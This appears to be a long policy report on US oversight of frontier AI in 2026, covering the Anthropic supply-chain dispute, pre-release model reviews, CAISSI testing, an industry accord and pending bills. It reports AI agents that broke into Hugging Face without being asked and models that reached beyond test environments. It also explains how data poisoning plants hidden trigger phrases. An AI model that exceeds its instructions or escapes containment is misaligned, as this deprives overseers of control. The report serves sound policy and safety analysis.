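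The ruling could also affect other suppliers, because every large AI company trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology industry association that supported Anthropic in court, also criticises the uncertainty for contractors.

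On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its main argument was that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance.

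The full court had apparently not decided by early December whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects that it will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, but the government's claim that little is at stake is hard to accept.

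The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts, but other federal agencies may use it. Contractors have to remove Claude from their Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### May a company's terms of use restrain the state?

The first argument for the state is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no vote on who runs Anthropic. If a company can forbid a lawful military use, its executives are making defence policy for everyone. The limits could also cause serious practical problems. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said, in a December 2025 meeting, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. There would be no time for that call with a missile on its way. Even when a company cannot enforce a limit, an officer may hesitate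 because of it, or lawyers may argue about what counts as "mass" surveillance.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he objects when a supplier takes the contract and keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on.

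On the other side, a company that sells to the government normally has a say in the terms, which the government can reject. The Pentagon's suppliers had accepted Anthropic's two limits for more than a year before anyone called those limits a threat. An engine maker can likewise state the temperatures at which its engine is safe without claiming control over military operations. Anthropic knows better than its customers how Claude fails, and disclosing a limit in the contract is more honest than selling the model for a task it might get wrong.

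"Lawful" is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government has a large say in what is lawful. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the main restriction on them is the Pentagon's own directive, which it can rewrite. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI would make it far easier to combine such records into a profile of almost anyone.

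Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance call for different answers. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability, which the Pentagon can test. The company could decline to guarantee Claude's reliability in such weapons without prohibiting that use. Surveillance is a question about citizens' rights, and one company's contract is a poor way to settle it because the agency can go to a competitor. By 1 May 2026, the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. Anthropic therefore never had the veto that Hegseth described. Congress could set a limit that binds every agency and supplier, but until it does, a company's refusal is one of the few checks available.

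None of this required the supply chain designation. As Lin noted, both sides agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier. If it disliked the terms, it could have ended the contract and accepted Amodei's offer to help it switch suppliers.

Michael still defends the designation. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two limits Lin describes, and Michael did not explain the difference.

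### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which turned the Pentagon's position towards Anthropic into a general policy. It replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that do national security work.

The memorandum's central rule is that agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the agencies depend on for their missions. Companies also must not be able to materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including work those companies do as subcontractors. Agency heads can grant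 exceptions of up to a year, for example for urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

It is unclear how this rule applies to a usage policy like Anthropic's. The company could not switch off Claude Gov, so under a narrow reading it already complied. Officials could reply that a contractual prohibition also "prevents use". The rule doesn't mention refusals that a developer has trained into a model, though these are the most likely way for a supplier's choices to affect a mission.

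The memorandum also tells agencies to get the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. It blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Several of its orders had deadlines:

| Order | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September 2026 |
| Set a policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 |
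| Plan adequate computing power and a range for testing AI | 3 September 2026 |
| Speed up purchasing from several suppliers | 3 October 2026 |
| Form security partnerships with companies | 3 October 2026 |
| Submit standard methods for testing national security AI | 3 October 2026 |

Under the White House's national security memorandum on AI, agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or for unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for following the law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses these passages as "lip service". They prohibit only what is already unlawful, so they add little for anyone worried about gaps in the law.

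### Should military AI be separate?

Some critics think the military should not rely on commercial models. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argue that the debate about dual-use AI has focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected what armed forces already do with AI, such as surveillance and finding targets. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial foundation models.

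Their security argument is that a commercial model gives an enemy new ways into a military system. Developers train these models on huge amounts of internet text, which anyone can add to. In an attack called data poisoning, an attacker publishes pages in which a rare phrase is always followed by a certain kind of output. If the developer collects those pages, the model may learn the connection, behave normally in tests, and misbehave only when the phrase appears. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 such documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The hidden phrase in their study only made the models produce gibberish, and frontier models are larger, so it is uncertain whether a more dangerous attack would work as easily.

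An enemy can also practise against the public version of a model for the price of a monthly subscription, whereas it has no similar access to an American fighter aircraft. If the military version shares most of its training with the public one, a trick that works on one may well work on the other.

Personal data raises a separate concern, because language models memorise some of their training text. In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. In an intelligence system, old or false details about a real person could help put the wrong name on a target list. Khlaaf and her colleagues also worry that hostile states could use the personal data in commercial models for their own surveillance and targeting. Separating American military systems from commercial models would not prevent this, because the commercial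 models would still exist. Developers would have to keep personal data out of the training text, which is very hard when that text comes from across the internet.

The main objection to separate models is the cost. A government programme would need far less money than the largest technology companies are spending, but it would compete with them for chips and engineers, many of whom could not easily get a security clearance. If it took several years, the military might receive a worse model than its soldiers could use at home. The memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to close this kind of gap.

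A separate military model might not be much safer than a commercial one. General language ability comes from training on huge amounts of ordinary text, and no army has enough of its own. A military model would probably have to learn from the internet too, with the same risk of data poisoning. Its owners could choose the data more carefully, but they would lose the millions of commercial users who find faults every day.

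Separation makes more sense for narrow tasks. A system that recognises tanks in drone footage needs well-labelled footage rather than a large part of the internet, and the Pentagon can collect and check that footage itself. Errors in these systems are also the most likely to kill someone. The memorandum lets agencies build their own AI where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Running a dedicated copy such as Claude Gov on military networks is a cheaper compromise. It stops the supplier from interfering from outside but does not remove poisoned or personal data already in the weights.

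### Can a customer also be the overseer?

An agency that needs a product may be reluctant to find fault with its maker. The US had this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, partly because critics thought the two jobs conflicted, and gave the regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

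The dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to leave a supplier. Hegseth called Anthropic a security risk but required it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos, while the White House described talks with the company as "productive and constructive". Other agencies were still working with Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to its newest models.

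The Pentagon eventually stopped working with Anthropic almost entirely. It set 30 September as the deadline for ending all such work, and in November Michael said it no longer used Claude for "war activities". An agency can therefore replace one supplier within months if competitors have similar models. But it could not replace all its suppliers, and switching between them would not help if they shared a weakness.

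Oversight also requires people who understand the models. Trump's June memorandum directs agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to attract them, and to create a reserve of AI experts from outside government. It does not give the size of the shortage, but the plan for a reserve suggests that agencies have too few experts. Many of the best candidates work for the government's suppliers and would probably return to them. In 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent weapons tester, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, by about half, to 46 people.

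Computing power is also scarce, judging by the order to plan for "adequate access" to it. Agencies without their own machines have to run their tests on a cloud company's, and cloud companies are seldom neutral. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to the government, sells it access to Claude, and owns a stake in Anthropic.

Access to the models is less of a problem. The Pentagon can question a model for as long as it likes without the developer watching, which few outside researchers can do. But it made little use of this advantage in March. Its main technical claim, made in Michael's memorandum, was a warning about hidden biases and back doors. The official record contains no sign that the Pentagon checked this claim, and no explanation of why its own tests could not find such flaws.

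Even a well-equipped buyer would look for different things than a regulator. The Pentagon needs to know whether a model works and follows instructions. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a criminal attack a hospital or might escape during the developer's own experiments.

An agency whose missions go more smoothly when a model refuses less is badly placed to decide how much the model should refuse. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on more restrictions than the Pentagon wanted, whereas a regulator would more often have to ask a company for more restrictions. This conflict of interest differs from the usual worry that an agency will become too friendly with its supplier.

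## How does the US government review models before release?

The US government asks developers to submit models for review voluntarily. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has the NSA decide which models are good enough at hacking to need a review. The government can then examine such a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with outside partners. The White House has kept the detailed rules secret.

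### The 2023 reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, describe how they protected the model weights, and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence.

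Critics complained that the order stretched a law written for wartime production, though no court ruled on the question. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed permanent rules that would require quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rules when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the tasks in Trump's own order resemble those in Biden's. It also describes a shift in emphasis from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

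### The 2026 order, clause by clause

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals with new models. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review.

Under the first clause, the agencies develop a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

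Unlike a threshold based on computation, a test of abilities can catch improvements made after the main training run. But a company can't put a model through a secret test until the model exists, while it can calculate how many operations a training run will use before starting it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks a developer should be able to predict before the end of training whether its model will face review. She suggests using a published threshold as a first screen, followed by tests of dangerous abilities.

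The second clause sets up the voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protection for trade secrets and safeguards against leaks.

These 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", who get it before the public does. News reports often incorrectly describe the period as the last month before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public gets it. It also sets no minimum length for the government's review, which could take two days. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

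The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let operators of critical infrastructure find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers have an equally capable model. Another section of the order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. But the order has no criteria for choosing partners, and early access is commercially valuable. A software company that gets the best model weeks before its competitors can repair its own products first. De Mooy calls the selection industrial policy without accountability.

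The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget, and that collecting so much sensitive information in federal systems could attract hackers.

Under its last clause, section 3 of the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. A later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

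| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold |
| Developer's part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| Legal basis for compulsion | Defense Production Act | None |
| Can a developer predict whether its model qualifies? | Yes, from the planned computation | Only by asking the government |
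| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Status | Revoked in January 2025 | In force |

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that a meeting with industry was set for the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official did not describe the framework's contents. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it.

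The White House said that it had discussed the review framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that officials showed it to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A start-up therefore may not know whether its next model qualifies for review, while its largest competitors can plan for it.

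The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether a participating developer may still share its model with foreign governments. The answer matters to the EU, which had a long wait for Mythos.

There are reasons to keep some of the review secret. A Semafor columnist argues that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on new methods of attack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thinks safety testing is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. Keeping the questions secret also makes a test more reliable. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, points out that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on the familiar questions without being equally good at the underlying task.

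These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but not the conditions that trigger a review. De Mooy notes that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Officials could announce that a model qualifies for review if it can break into a well-defended network without human help, but keep the design of the test network secret.

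### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government began to influence releases before it finished the framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages during the summer, restricting access for two weeks by De Mooy's account. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the administration as delaying the model and then approving it.

Two weeks is a modest delay, shorter than the 30 days in the order. De Mooy criticizes the procedure because nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when it ran out. She proposes a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific law and states its reasons. This rule would have made little difference to a two-week delay, but it would prevent officials from holding up a release indefinitely without making a decision.

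### What CAISSI tests

NIST's testing centre began examining unreleased models long before the 2026 order. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. It became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems.

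In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI said in its announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone bypassed its protections. The agreements also allow tests in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part.

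CAISSI's work covers more than hacking. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry test it had developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the test has 600 questions about chemistry that someone could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model got about two-thirds right. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. The results suggest a weakness in the safeguards, but a correct answer to a written question doesn't show that a beginner could make a chemical weapon.

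No developer or agency has to act on CAISI's results. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order, but that its findings had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a contest among the president's advisers. CAISI also had only a small part in the decisions on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on these models list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

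Transformer puts CAISI's funding this year at about $15 million, while its British counterpart has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. No statute defines CAISI's duties, so the administration can change them at will. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of models.

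The White House may be bringing the centre closer to the decisions. In October it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move might give technical evidence more weight than it had in June, but it would also put the testers directly under the president's staff.

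### Licensing in all but name?

A developer can legally release a covered frontier model without asking permission, although Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. De Mooy notes that an executive order cannot create compulsory rules or penalties unless it uses powers that Congress has already granted. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) quotes Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, who welcomed the order as "voluntary and phased". The alliance's members include major AI developers, which would have been unlikely to welcome a licensing requirement.

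Events after Trump signed the order support Conner's description. The government delayed GPT-5.6, and officials made clear that they could use export law again, as they had against Anthropic, if a developer failed to cooperate with the reviews. De Mooy thinks companies probably comply because resisting would hurt them more, which is plausible for a large developer that sells to federal agencies and has customers abroad.

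Anthropic's experience is also evidence that the review is not a licence. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though the government had reportedly approved its launch. With a licence, Anthropic could at least have cited its terms. No developer is known to have faced consequences for refusing a review, so it is unclear what would happen to one that did.

For the largest American developers, the review has much of the force of a licence but lacks the usual protections. Among these, De Mooy lists written reasons, a way to have restrictions lifted, and an appeal to another authority. A company with few customers abroad and no federal contracts has much less to fear and could ignore the review, whereas a licensing law would bind both kinds of company.

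The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models to the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics on the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists, because the government wants early oversight of all of them. The comparison fairly describes the order's purpose, but the order lets developers choose whether to ask for an opinion, while exporters of listed lasers must get permission.

### Biology and loss of control

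The order's threshold is based only on cyber abilities. General-purpose models that are very good at one technical subject are often good at others, so the threshold may well cover most general models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold would probably miss a specialised model trained on genomes, which Biden's lower threshold for biological data was meant to cover. CAISSI can test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but a poor result does not make a model a covered frontier model.

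The threshold also measures what a model can do, not what it will do without instructions. OpenAI's agents had the skill to break into Hugging Face and a tendency to use it when nobody had asked them to. A high score on the NSA's benchmark would reveal the skill, but finding the tendency requires a test in which a model works on a long task and has opportunities to exceed its instructions. The government could run such tests while it has access, but the order does not call for them.

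### Open-weight, internal and foreign models

Under the order, the government gets access to a model first, then trusted partners, then the public. This sequence depends on the developer controlling who has the model. Review before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. Officials mostly left open-source developers out of the August preview, and Meta was not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. According to a Politico report cited by Semafor, the review would apply only to US developers' top products and exempt lower-cost ones. That exemption spares small developers some trouble, but an inexpensive open-weight model may be more useful to criminals than a more expensive, monitored closed one.

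Internal deployment is also largely outside the review, because the 30-day period depends on a planned release. A developer may consult the government about a model still under development, but a company that keeps a model for its own engineers never reaches the stage at which the order asks for access. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

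Companies do review this stage themselves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from training to employee use, and another before outside release. Since the Hugging Face breach, the company has cut off its training systems from the internet and used teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses software tools. It also says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. These precautions are substantial, but OpenAI's own staff, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, decide whether a model has passed.

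The order does not exclude foreign developers by name, but a Chinese company is very unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, so the US government can test such a model only after its release. For example, NIST lists an evaluation of the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro from April 2026. Officials can use such evaluations to warn American users and to see how far Chinese developers have advanced, but by then anyone can download the weights.

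### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. The accord sets out four layers of control:

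1. Technical controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

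The accord therefore covers several risks that the June order leaves out, including biological threats, loss of control and dangers during training. But the reports go to the company's board, and the published commitments don't give the government or the public a right to see them.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, including a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

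On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the companies and set the first dates. CNA (2026) quotes the White House statement on most of those dates. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, has a fuller quotation about the technical controls.

| Due | Step | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
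| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for the technical controls | "Agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim" |

Each company must hire its auditor a month before it has to have minimum standards, so at first the auditor may have little to measure the company against. For the technical controls, companies only have to announce a plan by the December date, and each can propose its own timetable for carrying it out. It is unclear whether the six companies will share one minimum standard or each write their own.

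The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work to published accounting standards and can lose the right to practise. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments for the NSA's reviews. These centres do not depend on money from the developers because their contracts restrict outside work.

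### If a company does not comply

Neither the June order nor the accord contains a penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Any legal consequences for ignoring either would have to come from other laws.

| Arrangement | Is it compulsory? | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | No | None under the order; the government could turn to export law |
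| Testing by CAISSI | No | None specified in the announcement |
| White House accord | No | None in the accord; possible lawsuits if a broken promise misled or harmed someone |
| Anthropic's security commitments of 30 June | They were part of a settlement | Commerce may restore the licence requirement |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, for large developers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |

The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, including by breaking their public promises. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The commission would have an easier case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor than against one whose board committee did not meet in January, because the companies promised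 only to "aim" for that meeting.

According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the accord, like the ten practices of October, may also influence what is considered reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign it. If a model caused serious damage, the victims' lawyers could ask why its developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did. California can enforce the accord's controls directly if a large developer writes them into its SB 53 safety framework.

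A president could also use the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers, as Biden did, without waiting for Congress. Using it to make a developer hand over a model for testing would be more aggressive and would probably lead to a lawsuit.

Companies have a mixed record on their last set of commitments to the White House. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and others made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safety testing, security and transparency. After Trump won the 2024 election, reporters asked 16 signatories whether they would keep them. Only some said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. A review by MIT Technology Review in the summer of 2024 had found progress on testing and cybersecurity, but less on public reporting and on ways for outsiders to report problems.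 The 2026 accord leaves most of the checking to auditors the companies hire and directors on their own boards.

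## Which national institutions could close the gaps?

A voluntary review binds only companies that have something to lose by refusing, whereas a statute could bind every developer. Several bills for such a statute were pending in Congress in December 2026. Proposals from inside and outside Congress fall into six options: compulsory reporting, a review agency with emergency powers, published hazard levels with resident examiners, licensed private auditors, review boards inside companies, and public ownership. They differ in what triggers them, which stage of a model's life they cover, what legal power they need, who has the expertise to run them, and how they could fail. Commercial satellite imaging, another private dual-use industry, has operated under a federal licensing law for decades, and its history helps in judging several of these options.

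### A licensing law for satellites

High-resolution satellite images can help a farmer estimate a harvest or an army choose a target. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, nobody under US jurisdiction may operate a private imaging satellite without a licence from the Commerce Department. Its weather and oceans agency, NOAA, handles the applications, and the departments of Defense and State advise on the conditions. A company can demand a hearing if Commerce acts against it. The licence is required for operating the satellite, regardless of who paid for it, who buys the images or whether they cross a border. US law has no equivalent requirement for operating frontier models.

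For years, American satellite companies could not sell ordinary customers pictures sharper than 50 centimetres per pixel. Officials could also order a company to stop photographing an area during a crisis, a power known as shutter control. A 1996 law barred American firms from selling pictures of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign companies, which in practice meant a limit of two metres per pixel.

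The limits kept the sharpest American commercial images from foreign armies for some years, though outsiders can't measure how much that mattered. There is no public record of a formal shutter-control order. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency instead paid about $2 million a month for exclusive rights to images of the area from Ikonos, the leading American commercial satellite. That avoided a lawsuit over press freedom, but no government could afford to buy up every use of a popular AI model.

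Foreign competition then gradually weakened the limits. From about 2012 a French satellite offered pictures of Israel about four times as sharp as those American firms could sell, yet Commerce did not relax its two-metre limit on images of Israel until 2020. In 2014 it relaxed the general limit to 25 centimetres after the satellite company DigitalGlobe complained about foreign rivals. A German satellite was producing one-metre radar images for sale in 2007, but no American company launched a commercial radar satellite until 2018. Strict licence terms were probably one reason for the delay.

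Since 2020, the conditions on an American satellite-imaging licence have depended on who else sells similar images. If customers can buy them abroad, the licence has few conditions. If only American companies sell them, the operator must obey shutter-control orders. If nobody else sells them, officials may add restrictions that last up to three years. NOAA removed 39 of these temporary restrictions in 2023.

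A similar rule for AI would lift limits on selling a model once equally good ones were available for download, and would make officials justify new limits every few years. But foreign availability is a reason to relax limits on selling a capability, not requirements to handle it safely. OpenAI's agents would have harmed Hugging Face just as much if a Chinese laboratory had owned an equally good model. AI is also harder to license than satellites, which are few and can be tracked by anyone. The satellite capability that worries officials is largely image resolution, which can be measured in centimetres.

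### Compulsory reporting

Reporting requirements interfere least with developers. The most detailed are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, even if nobody is hurt.

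This rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so its report would have been due by 23 July. The bill exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but not loss of control. However, its list of terms does not define "loss of control", and a company might argue that agents still working on their assigned test were never out of control.

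A bill introduced on the same day shows how easily the wording can go wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give developers 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The Hugging Face breach, which led to the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

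Officials can learn from incident reports what has gone wrong, but not what a model can do. To help fill that gap, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, much as California does. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes another bill, from June, that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities.

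Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed something similar. Her framework, which the committee announced in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, among other things. That wording might have covered the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found, even though they were not an incident. Congress would do better to name such discoveries explicitly. It would also have to pay for very secure storage, because foreign intelligence services would try to steal a government file of ways to break the internet's encryption.

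A reporting system needs fewer experts than the other options, but it fails if companies hide incidents or classify them as minor. Employees can expose some of these incidents, and Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has been in a House committee since May 2025, would protect those who do. Someone must also investigate the reports. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create an investigations board inside CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The board would establish the causes of major incidents but could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not expose anyone to liability. Air accident investigations follow a similar principle, that people speak more freely to investigators who cannot punish them.

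Some critics doubt that the danger justifies much regulation. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, puts the odds of an AI catastrophe "on the low side" and would rather apply existing laws to particular industries. This is a reasonable argument against licensing every model. But industry regulators look at how banks or hospitals use AI, and none of them was responsible for an experiment on OpenAI's servers. If Lorica is right, a few years of compulsory reports would also be the easiest way to show that the risk is low.

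### A review agency with emergency powers

A report alone cannot stop a dangerous release. Rasser wants a permanent AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, so that officials no longer have to rely on those in export law. The agency would review any developer's frontier model that raised a security concern, and the remedy would be proportionate to the danger.

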